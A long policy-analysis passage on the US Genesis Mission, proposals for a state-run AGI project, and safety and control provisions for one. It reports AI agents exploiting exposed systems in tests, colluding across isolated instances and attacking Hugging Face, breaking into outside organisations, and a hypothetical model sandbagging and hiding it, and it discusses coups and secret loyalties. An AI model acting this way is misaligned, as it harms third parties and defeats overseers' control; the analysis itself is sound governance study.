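The most widely reported figure is larger but much less certain. In July 2026 Kratsios announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from over 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) gives no breakdown and says the agencies will contribute datasets and research facilities as well as grants, so it is unclear how much of the total is new money.

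Companies and other partners had pledged more than $800 million by July, according to the Department of Energy (2026), and $2.5 billion by November. The pledges include cash, computing time, access to AI models and help from the partners' experts. The non-cash pledges are useful to a researcher who needs a model, but their stated value depends on the company's own prices, so a credit for $10 million of computing may cost the company much less to provide.

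Japan became the first foreign partner in June 2026. The two governments plan to spend $500 million each over five years on eleven joint research teams and computing. According to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), the plan is "subject to the availability of future appropriations", so neither contribution is guaranteed.

This funding is far below the scale of a megaproject. The rejected request for $1.2 billion was about 1% of the $122 billion that Berg and Ho give as the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak year. The $5 billion and the $2.5 billion together would come to about 6%, even if agencies and companies delivered everything in a single year. Like a megaproject, the Genesis Mission was started by the government. It also partly pools resources, since its platform combines computing power and data, but much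 of the money goes to hundreds of separate research teams.

### A program to use AI in research

The order defines the Genesis Mission as an effort "to accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery", not as a race to AGI. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and it asks for "domain-specific" models, each serving a particular field of science. It required the first list of challenges to cover manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors.

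One sentence does promise a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and one of the challenges announced in July is to design more efficient chips, partly for AI computing. The program could therefore help frontier labs indirectly. But it has no team, budget or deadline for building its own general-purpose model, and gets such models from the companies.

The Department of Energy's list of collaborators when the program began included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, IBM, AMD and Nvidia. AMD is a partner in one of the new supercomputers at the national laboratories, and Oracle and Nvidia are partners in two others, according to the department's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026). The order directs the department to arrange such partnerships through research agreements, data-use agreements and licences, which companies can decline.

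Anyone who wants the state to control frontier AI will find this arrangement inadequate. Wright can set priorities for his department's own supercomputers, but he cannot tell OpenAI what to train next, delay a release or halt a dangerous training run. The order does not invoke the Defense Production Act or grant anything like the DX rating the USCC wanted. If a lab withdrew its models from the platform, the department would have only whatever remedies the contract provided.

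This is hardly a defect for the program's stated purpose, since a materials scientist needs a capable model and doesn't need the power to block the next one. The department also has some bargaining power. The order describes the government's scientific datasets as the largest such collection in the world, and officials could make access to them conditional on a lab's conduct. A lab that disliked the conditions could still refuse them and continue its commercial work.

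As of late November 2026, no new law had given the program power over private labs. In December 2025, Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah introduced the GENESIS Act, which would give the order "the force and effect of law" (House of Representatives, 2025). This would prevent a later president from cancelling the program by executive order, but it would not let the program direct companies, because the order itself contains no such power. Gil was still asking for a law of this kind in June 2026, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which got a leader in October 2026, is a separate effort.

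### Safety provisions

Unlike the USCC's recommendation and the Stargate announcement, the order contains safety provisions, nearly all of them about security. The platform must meet federal standards for cybersecurity, classified information and supply chain security. The department must set "uniform and stringent" rules for outside collaborators who use its data, models or computers, including that they comply with privacy law and export controls. It must also apply "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" to everyone who seeks access.

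These duties bind the department, but outsiders can do little to enforce them. By its own terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The annual report goes to the president and need not go to Congress. Its six required topics do not include security breaches, accidents or AI systems that misbehave.

No provision of the order concerns loss of control over AI. Suppose a biologist passes the vetting and starts an agent that plans experiments for a robotic laboratory. The rules cover who she is and which data she may use, but nothing in the order requires anyone to test the agent first, limit the equipment it can operate or make sure somebody can shut it down. The closest provision is a review of robotic laboratories, which must cover the "technical and operational standards needed". Officials could use that review to set such limits, but they don't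 have to.

The omission was unremarkable in November 2025, when few people outside AI safety research worried about agents leaving their test environments. It became harder to defend in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI, one of the program's partners, broke into Hugging Face. That month, the White House announced challenges that included building laboratories that run their own experiments and using agents to speed up the design and testing of nuclear weapon components. The announcement described no controls on the agents. Existing rules for biological and nuclear work still apply, but most were written when people planned every step.

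Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a February event at which Gil had addressed the risks of AI. He expected progress in fusion and quantum computing to win over people who worry about scaling AI quickly, and younger scientists to change attitudes. His prediction about public opinion may be sound, but it doesn't address the question of control.

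The department has also begun to make some of its models public. In August 2026 it launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2025), and it says it will release models with open weights. Anyone can download such a model, so the order's vetting rules cannot limit who uses it, and the department cannot recall it. This matters little for a model that predicts the strength of an alloy, but it could matter a great deal for one trained on the biology of dangerous microbes.

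## How large a state-run AI project could be and how it might be organised

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that by the end of 2027 a US project on the scale of Apollo could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic on a chip). That is nearly 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 500 times the largest training run they knew of.

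### From dollars to a training run

The calculation begins with $244 billion a year for three years, based on NASA's share of GDP at the height of Apollo. Berg and Ho assume that 80% of the money goes on hardware and that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. They take their starting price from Nvidia's H100 chip, which delivered about 22 billion FLOP per second per dollar. The project then uses all its chips on a single model for 100 days.

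| Step | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, at 2025 prices | $244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) | $779 billion |
| Rated speed | × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| 100 days at rated speed | × 8.64 million seconds | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 100 days at realistic speed | × 0.4 × 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The 0.4 reflects that chips in training reach only about 40% of their rated speed, largely because they wait for data. The 2 reflects a switch to less precise numbers, which chips can process twice as fast. The result is about 5,700 times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although Berg and Ho describe it as about 10,000 times.

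Berg and Ho's headline figure lies between this result and a second estimate, which follows the trend in Nvidia's sales. They value the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and expect buyers to add about $230 billion a year. If the government pooled most of it, the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. The Apollo budget alone would buy about 17 million. They estimate that a training run on 27 million chips would use 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but the assumptions in the table give a little under 2 × 10²⁹. Such discrepancies matter little because the estimate aims only for the right order of magnitude.

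The electricity estimate is less reliable. Berg and Ho think 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average of 5.7. They start from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10,200 watts, add 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. On those figures, 27 million H100s would draw 38 gigawatts, and newer chips might halve that. Reaching 7.4 also requires multiplying by the 40% utilisation figure, which they appear to have done. But a chip waiting for data still draws much of its power, so the real demand could be about twice as high.

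This weakens Berg and Ho's claim that power would not hold the project back. Energy companies planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho suggest concentrating it in one place. Plants above 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, so the government would use the Defense Production Act to get equipment sooner. If the project needed 15 gigawatts, those gas plants would fall well short, and training would have to be spread across several sites. Alternatively, Berg and Ho suggest enlarging a site such as Abilene and requisitioning power from nearby plants. The Act no longer allows requisitioning, so the government would have to buy that electricity or find another law.

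The estimate also assumes ample money and political support, and that spending starts in 2025. Spending did not start then, so a government that began now would finish around the end of the decade. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the chip supply, that such large purchases would raise prices, and that engineers need time for smaller trial runs however many chips they have.

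### What companies already spend

In 2025 an Apollo-sized budget for AI still looked extraordinary. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). US GDP in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion, based on the $30.5 trillion that Berg and Ho's percentages imply for 2025 and the 6.2% annual rate of nominal growth in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

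| Spending | Share of GDP | Equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| Apollo alone, peak year | 0.4% | $128 billion |
| All of NASA at Apollo's height, as Berg and Ho count it | 0.8% | $256 billion |
| Four technology companies, 2026 plans | about 2.3% | $720–740 billion |

The 0.8% figure may be too high. Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Apollo's spending was 0.4% of GDP, NASA's was about 0.6%. Either way, the four companies together are spending several times as much. Each company's spending also exceeds the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, including that of Meta, the smallest spender, which plans to spend at least $135 billion.

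Some of this money goes to things other than AI, and some is spent outside the United States. Amazon also builds warehouses, for example, and its cloud division accounted for about two-thirds of its capital spending in the third quarter. But narrower estimates are similar. In Forbes Croatia's *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a* (2026), the research firm TS Lombard estimates US investment in AI and data centres at about 2% of GDP this year, while China spends about 0.4% of its GDP on data centres. Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history* reports a projection, published by the Brookings Institution, that such investment will average 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

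Private companies can now fund AI projects so large that in 2020 it was reasonable to think only a state could pay for them. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, judged that an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which they put at about $80 billion a year, would be effectively beyond the means of private companies. Private money still has limits, however. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, and that they and a fourth company together lost $900 billion in market value in one day after announcing their results. Google's parent company and Meta plan to raise $180 billion between them by selling shares. If investors became unwilling to provide more money, the state might be the only funder left, and the argument about a federal backstop would return.

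### What a state could still add

An Apollo-sized budget would be about a third of what the four companies spend, and some of it would only bid up the price of scarce chips. Combining existing resources would achieve more. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. However, many of the existing chips now serve paying customers in a growing business (Amazon's cloud sales rose 39% in a year). A government that took over the chips for one giant training run would shut down part of the business that pays for them.

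A state could also get more chips made by guaranteeing to buy them, as Operation Warp Speed did with Covid vaccines. Barnett and Scher repeat a rumour that TSMC expands cautiously because it doesn't want to risk its own money, and they ask what would change if a government gave the company a $1 trillion contract.

In the Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, Benson Pham, a student at San Diego State University, argues that companies cannot secure power lines, nuclear licences and grid connections by themselves, because these need authority across many jurisdictions and commitments that last longer than a firm's planning horizon. He is right about the obstacle, but the federal government also lacks some of that authority, because states issue many of the permits.

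Security is a better argument for state involvement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares corporate, national and allied projects and rates a national project as probably the most secure, because a government can impose strict checks on staff, buildings and networks. A state also has powers of compulsion that companies lack. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a state project that monopolised the necessary computing power could effectively ban frontier training anywhere else, even without a law.

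### Who would command and who would own the model

Proposals for organising such a project borrow from different historical programs. No proposal specifies everything in the table below, so some entries are inferences from the program it is modelled on.

| Model | Who commands | Who owns the AI model | What happens to rival labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret project | A director who answers to the president or the military | The state | They join or lose access to chips |
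| Apollo-style program | A civilian agency, through contracts | Depends on the contracts | They compete for contracts and keep their other business |
| Operation Warp Speed for AI | Each lab, working towards official targets | The lab that trained it | They carry on, with help from the state |
| State control without ownership | Officials, through compulsory orders and contract terms | The company, although the state directs its work | They remain separate companies under common direction |

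Of these models, only a single secret project would reliably end the race between American labs, but merging the labs would be difficult. Barnett and Scher note that many labs use foreign subsidiaries and contractors, and ask whether this would hamper a government that wanted to shut down dangerous work. The same arrangements would also complicate a government takeover.

Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, argue against a secret military project in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They think it would concentrate power and make the public distrust AI. They cite nuclear power as a warning, because it is still associated with the bomb even though, by their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They add that a race to build power stations and data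 centres would favour China, which is expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States.

Chessen and Martell want a public, civilian program like Apollo instead. It would help schools and small businesses use AI, pay for research into safety and into alternatives to current methods, build up national data and energy supplies, and include diplomacy with China. They expect AGI to be useful in almost every field, so they think the country that applies it most widely would gain more than the country that invents it.

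Chessen and Martell's program may well be a better policy than a secret race, but it doesn't much resemble Apollo. NASA had one goal and was its own customer, while this program has seven objectives and depends on businesses and households adopting the results. The federal energy research of the 1970s may therefore be the closer precedent. The program would also leave the labs free to race each other.

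The economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye makes a narrower proposal in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). His goal is "AIR-10", an AI researcher that could compress ten years of AI progress into one. The government would define the goal and the tests for it, coordinate computing power, fund a few long shots and protect the labs from spies. Laye draws on a workshop where six forecasters and five policy experts doubted that the government could manage the work directly, because most of the talent is in a few private companies. The participants did find a serious gap in those companies' defences against espionage.

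Laye gives no evidence for his certainty that a well-coordinated effort would achieve AIR-10 within a year. The comparison with vaccines is also weaker than it looks, because AI companies already take the kind of financial risk that the government took on for vaccine makers. Laye's plan includes tests of whether a lab has reached the goal, but he doesn't mention a regulator that could refuse the product, as the FDA can.

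Pham models state control without ownership on the War Production Board, which ran the US war economy from 1942 to 1945. The board put business executives in senior posts, guaranteed purchases and left companies to run the factories. By 1944 it had converted about 90% of US manufacturing to war production. An AI equivalent could tell OpenAI and Google which systems to train while their shareholders still owned the companies.

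Pham's actual proposal, a National AGI Consortium, is much milder. Its board would have a private-sector majority, so the state would coordinate the labs more than control them. Companies would match federal funding, and Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years. The consortium could not develop AGI products of its own, a rule taken from SEMATECH, a group of fourteen American chipmakers that the Defense Department half-funded from the late 1980s.

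### Whether AGI is close enough for money to reach it

Money and organisation help only when the science is ready. Levin and Maas point out that in 1932 the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which problems to give to engineers. By 1942 physicists had divided the work into parts that different teams could tackle at once, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives. Levin and Maas say that a field at this stage is on the "runway", meaning that an effort the size of the Manhattan Project could complete the work within a few years.

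In 2020 they thought AI had probably not reached the runway. They took seriously the possibility that it had, if simply enlarging existing models would be enough. They also considered that there might never be a runway, because a single cheap discovery might suddenly make AGI possible. To tell these cases apart, they suggested looking for six signs:

- a list of sub-problems that together add up to AGI
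- a known relationship between resources and results
- progress that depends more on equipment than on rare talent
- several approaches that teams can pursue in parallel
- quick feedback from experiments
- unusual behaviour by companies and governments, which may know more than they publish

AI's dependence on equipment is now obvious. GPT-3, the most startling model of 2020, took an estimated $12 million of computing to train. Levin and Maas cited the absence of any lab with multibillion-dollar annual funding as evidence that AGI was not within reach. By that standard, the spending of 2026 is strong evidence that it is. But a firm that can sell all its computing power will add more whether or not AGI is near, and Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year. Fitzgerald counts mentions of "superintelligence" in the companies' quarterly reporting, and the latest count for Amazon and Google was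 zero.

Other signs are mixed. Berg and Ho estimate how many FLOP a given budget would buy, but they offer no way to calculate how many AGI would require. There is also no agreed list of sub-problems, partly because people still disagree about what AGI is. AIR-10 is more promising in this respect because a manager could test for it. Several labs are working in parallel, but Chessen and Martell complain that private investment leans heavily towards one family of methods. Small experiments give results quickly, but the largest training runs take months and depend on earlier trial runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, took longer and needed much more human effort than expected.

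The case that AI has reached the runway is therefore much stronger than it was in 2020, but it rests mainly on spending, which a boom in useful products would also explain. Companies have already spent several times the sum that Levin and Maas had in mind. If money and staff are enough to reach AGI, the sprint has started without the state, and a government could speed it up mainly by pooling the companies' resources. If AGI still needs a new idea, spending another 0.8% of GDP might not help much.

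A government could easily be wrong about whether the science is ready for a large AI project. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year pursuing something close to what people now call AGI, and Levin and Maas think it misjudged how near the goal was. They also warn that a government unsure whether the science was ready might start a sprint anyway, for fear that a rival would start first.

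## Safety provisions designed for a state-run project

None of the government programs examined so far has a rule for stopping an AI system that its own operators have come to distrust. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) drafts such rules for a centralised project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether the project would be wise. It draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but doesn't name them or say how many there were. The interviews therefore add little authority, and the case for the proposals depends on their reasoning and on the existing institutions they copy.

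Her starting point is that nobody knows how hard it will be to control AI systems more intelligent than people. A project should therefore keep measuring the difficulty, keep open the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the beginning for what it would do with AGI. (The report promises four priorities but sets out only these three.)

### The seven safety features

**Information escalation.** Engineers will probably notice a dangerous ability before the officials who could act on it. Technical teams would therefore report every quarter, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time urgent messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. An engineer who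 disagreed with a manager could take the dispute to an expert panel and stay anonymous by sending a representative. These rules would ensure that bad news reached leaders promptly. They would take up some testing time, and false alarms would be common at first because Hastings-Woodhouse wants low reporting thresholds until the tests improve.

**Pause protocols.** Any technician could halt a training run by asking a duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The technician would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and a longer pause would need more senior approval. Toyota's assembly workers have a similar power to stop the production line. The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints: before training, after the initial training, before staff used the model internally, and before anyone gave it wider access. Developers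 would need a safety case to continue, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use.

The checkpoints reverse the burden of proof by requiring the project to show that continuing is safe, not just that its tests have found no danger. They could also cause the longest delays. A false alarm might hold up the project for an hour, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so the project might have to wait at a checkpoint for a scientific breakthrough.

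**Board oversight.** Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse a larger training run or a new internal use of a model. The closest precedent for its membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, and no more than three from one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but the AGI board's decisions would be binding. The AGI board could settle reversible questions by simple majority but would need a supermajority to restart training after a pause.

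The board is meant to prevent people who want to win a race from judging whether racing is safe. In 1945 four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they had no vote and their advice was not binding. Deliberation might take days or weeks, and a refusal could last indefinitely. Suitable members would also be hard to find, since many accomplished machine learning researchers have never studied catastrophic risks, and many of those who have studied them work for the labs.

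**Audit and risk monitoring.** Auditors would check that staff followed the rules and that the safety methods worked, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint, because an official who wants to train the next model has a reason to understate the risk. Both teams could do much of their work without delaying the project. The risk estimates would be unreliable, though, since experts disagree enormously about these risks, and people can trust a precise-looking percentage more than they should.

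A geopolitics division would track rival projects and write plans for five crises: a US pause, a threat of war, a Chinese AGI, the theft of a model, and an attempted coup inside the project. It would be independent of the teams building AGI, because they might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. The Manhattan Project's long-lasting fear of a German bomb shows how a bad estimate of a rival can keep up the pressure to hurry. The division would cause almost no delay, and an accurate report could remove a reason to rush.

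**A verification project** at a national laboratory such as Sandia would develop ways to check whether a country was obeying a treaty that limited AI. Such checks could ease the mistrust that keeps a race going. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, but a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace, so the laboratory would work on controls built into the chips. One estimate puts a convincing prototype 18 months away, and wide deployment could take several years. The main drawback is that the government might have to divert some of Nvidia's chip designers to the task.

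Under a plan for automated research, the board would limit how much authority AI systems could have over AI research and how much they could speed it up. If they made research 30 times faster, people would need at least 30 times as many hours of review to keep up. The limits would stop staff from losing track of work they nominally supervised. They would also slow the project by design, and a rival without such limits could catch up.

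Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that obeying all these rules would delay AGI until the science of testing and control improved. A single project would at least remove the pressure from domestic competitors to weaken the rules, but not the pressure from abroad, which would probably be why the government had started the project.

### Spies, saboteurs and secure sites

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI worry more about theft. Their report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces operators. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every US frontier lab. If so, the United States has no real lead to protect, because an advance at a private lab may reach the Chinese military before the American one.

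Security would have to protect research ideas as well as the model's weights. Current and former lab researchers said a ten-minute conversation could convey an idea that makes training ten times more efficient. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable model, and said managers left them unfixed for months after hearing about them.

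Sabotage looked even easier. After touring a large AI data centre, a former operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. The facility was worth about $2 billion, and the authors estimated that the missing protection would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

Many of a data centre's weaknesses come from its equipment. Chinese factories make parts for most of the transformer substations that power data centres, and one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small chips that monitor servers. Nearly all of TSMC's capacity for packaging AI chips, the step that joins them to memory and power, is in Taiwan. A packaging plant in Arizona would add only about a tenth of TSMC's planned packaging capacity in 2028.

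Harris and Harris want new data centres built far from cities, with intelligence agencies involved in the design and components from American or otherwise trusted suppliers. They propose purchase guarantees to persuade manufacturers to build factories in the United States, and intrusive vetting and continuous monitoring of staff, including checks of their personal phones. One expert thought that defences against most operations by the best state hackers would take 18 months to two years, and the strongest defences would almost certainly need new buildings. Vetting could also deprive the project of people it needed, since a senior researcher at one lab said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad.

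The two authors also think defence alone would fail, so the project should disrupt Chinese AI work from its first day. This could undo much of the safety that the guarded sites provide. Katzke and Futerman argued against racing because a rival might attack a US project out of fear. American sabotage would give China both a grievance and a reason to fear US intentions.

Much of the report's evidence comes from unnamed sources, and redactions hide the methods of attack and parts of the proposed strategy. Withholding those methods is responsible, but outsiders can't check the findings. The claim that China has penetrated every lab relies heavily on the judgement of former officials. Public cases, such as a former Google engineer's theft of AI secrets for Chinese firms, show only that espionage happens. The report also values a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure at $275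 billion instead of the usual $137 billion, on the grounds that money buys more inside China. That adjustment makes little sense for chips bought on world markets.

The sabotage finding is the easiest to act on. A government could test it privately at one site, and the repair would waste little money if the operator had exaggerated. The government would need much better evidence to justify rebuilding supply chains and moving the labs' research to remote sites.

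### Loss of control and the right to give orders

Harris and Harris also take seriously the possibility that the AI itself would cause the disaster. They describe a hacking test in which a fault prevented OpenAI's o1-preview model from reaching its target. The model found a control system that the testers had left exposed and, without being told to, used it to get the answer. Harris and Harris discussed the danger with 12 current or former lab researchers, whose typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence ranged from 10% to 80%. Because the group was small and unnamed and its estimates varied so widely, they show that the researchers disagree more than they measure the risk.

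Under one proposal, the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would each have to approve major decisions. A full-time expert would serve as a kind of ombudsman for AI control and report directly to the project's leadership. Researchers would test models for deception, and nobody would use a highly persuasive model alone. The government would pay for control research because investors have little reason to. This system would probably move faster than a board created by Congress, but everyone with a say would work inside the project, and the ombudsman would have only "some amount of authority".

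Harris and Harris draw on nuclear command to address who may give a superintelligence orders. Nuclear commanders use codes and independent checks so that one person acting alone cannot launch a missile, although the president needs nobody's consent to order a launch. An AI project could similarly require several keyholders to approve a sensitive instruction. Those keyholders would have to understand what they were approving, because a written instruction to an AI could cover almost anything, while a nuclear order covers little more than where to aim and whether to fire. Harris and Harris leave open how many keyholders there should be, which decisions would need their approval, and how to remove a compromised keyholder.

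### One project or several

Even if the AI obeyed perfectly, a centralised project would carry the risk of a coup that Katzke and Futerman described. A leader who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse, but capable AI systems could do much of their work. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to attempt such a coup. A small group with exclusive access to the best model could use it to hack opponents, plan strategy or persuade the public. Somebody might also give the model a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve everyone while favouring one person.

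Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs this danger against the benefits of merging the labs. A single project would stop Western companies from pushing each other to neglect safety, although regulation might achieve much of the same. Pooling computing power might also give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause and test its models. But China might merge its own labs in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American effort. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

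The security argument is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government help, but it would be a more attractive target. Forethought thinks merging projects would be more likely to stop weaker thieves from stealing the model than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying.

The effect on the concentration of power is easier to predict. Staff at competing labs can recognise misconduct at another lab and have a reason to expose it. The labs also sell their best models to attract customers, which gives the rest of society some of the same capabilities. A merger would remove both checks and bring the project closer to the White House. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good for this reason, though it calls this conclusion very uncertain.

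Keeping several labs does not guarantee that power stays dispersed. Harris and Harris warn that automated research could leave a private lab's most advanced work under the control of a few people, or even one. *ai centralization and the one ring*, an openly one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happened next, including whether to give power back. That project could be run by a company as easily as by a state.

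Several checks could make a single project less dangerous. Other companies could adapt its model and compete to sell the results, and the law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Congress could receive regular reports, as it already does twice a year from the Defense Department's inspector general, who leaves military secrets out of the public version. Forethought also wants more technical expertise in Congress, since legislators need it to assess the reports.

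Published rules for the model's behaviour would help outsiders too. If the rules required the model to refuse to help any official, including the president, rig an election, auditors could test whether it refused. They could also look for secret loyalties in its training data and code. If the rules were secret and the model helped one party but not the other, outsiders might struggle to distinguish this from ordinary error.

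All these checks depend on government policy, which the project's leaders might change once the project was powerful enough. A company in a competitive market has to keep selling useful products or it will lose business, whereas a single project shares its model only as long as the policy requires it to.

### A deceptive model and a rival three months behind

Imagine that the project's newest model has started helping with research inside the data centre. An engineer finds that it deliberately did badly on tests of its hacking ability and tried to hide this from the testers. Intelligence officers believe that a Chinese project is three months behind. (The oversight committee in the fictional scenario *AI 2027* faces a similar choice.)

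Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, the engineer asks the duty officer to halt the work and sends the evidence to the auditors and the risk team within the hour. If the auditors and risk team find it credible, the board and a senior White House official hear about it within several more hours. Work cannot resume until the developers present a safety case and two-thirds of the board vote to allow it. On a board of five, that means four votes, so any two members could keep the project paused.

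The risk team now has to estimate what a pause would achieve. Suppose it thinks that continuing without one carries a 10% chance of losing control of the model, and that two months of repairs would reduce this to 4%. Suppose also that the intelligence officers think the delay would raise the chance of China reaching superintelligence first from 5% to 15%. The pause would reduce one risk by 6 percentage points and increase the other by 10. With these invented numbers, it is worthwhile only if losing control would be more than about 1.7 times as bad as a Chinese victory. A Chinese project might also lose control of its own system, which makes the two outcomes harder to compare.

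Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, so it is not supposed to make that comparison, though she admits that the line between the two is blurred. If the board had set its limit at 1%, the project would stay paused after the repairs, however close China was. Under Harris and Harris's scheme, the strategy leader could argue for continuing because of the rival. The leader responsible for control could block the decision if all three leaders had to agree, but the other two could outvote that person if two votes were enough.

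A president who cared most about the three-month lead would have several ways around the rules.

| Provision | What it would require here | What a president could do |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Send the evidence to the board, the auditors and the White House | Ignore the warning or restrict who may read it |
| Pause protocols | Stop the model's work until there is a safety case | Order staff to resume, in defiance of the board |
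| Board oversight | Win a supermajority before resuming | Try to replace members, or ask Congress to change the law |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Investigate the deception and estimate the remaining risk | Dismiss the inspector general or reject the estimate |
| Geopolitics division | Check the three-month estimate and prepare to tell China about the pause | Refuse to tell China or negotiate |
| Verification project | Offer a way to confirm that both sides have stopped | Decline to offer it |
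| Automated research plan | Take the model off AI research | Call its work a military use, outside the board's authority |

The proposal lets the president order a halt alone but leaves the final decision to resume with the board. This is sensible because a mistaken halt is usually easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous system. But it would work only if board members could refuse the president and keep their jobs. In 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, both institutions that the proposal uses as models. Congress could allow removal only for misconduct, but a lawsuit over a dismissal might easily last longer than the three-month lead.

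Congress could also refuse to pay for a project that broke the law. Harris and Harris would weaken that threat by giving the project money that doesn't expire at the end of the year, so that budget disputes couldn't interrupt its work. They acknowledge that lawmakers dislike such funding because it reduces their control. The project could continue for months after Congress decided to stop it if it had enough money saved.

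## The rogue agent incidents of 2026 and the federal response

In 2026, AI agents from several US companies broke into outside computer systems while their developers were testing or training them. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The federal government responded with a voluntary accord, two task forces and an investigation of the industry, but it did not start a state AI project or take control of any lab.

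### What the agents did

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July. The agents had been taking part in a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

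*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Dario Amodei, 2026) acknowledged that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and considers the attack a grave warning, so he had no reason to play down the harm.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. One of the models had published code that ended up running on 15 systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counted four Anthropic cases by the end of September and mentioned one at Meta.

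In September Transluce, an independent evaluation lab, revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked US and Australian government websites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. On 20 September another OpenAI agent, this one in training, reached an outside chatbot it was not supposed to access, and OpenAI stopped the training run.

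All of these incidents were containment breaches rather than rogue AI outbreaks, since nobody has reported that any of the agents copied themselves to computers outside their developer's control. The code on the 15 systems comes closest to an outbreak, but it is a program that a model wrote, not a copy of the model, and it can't plan what to do next.

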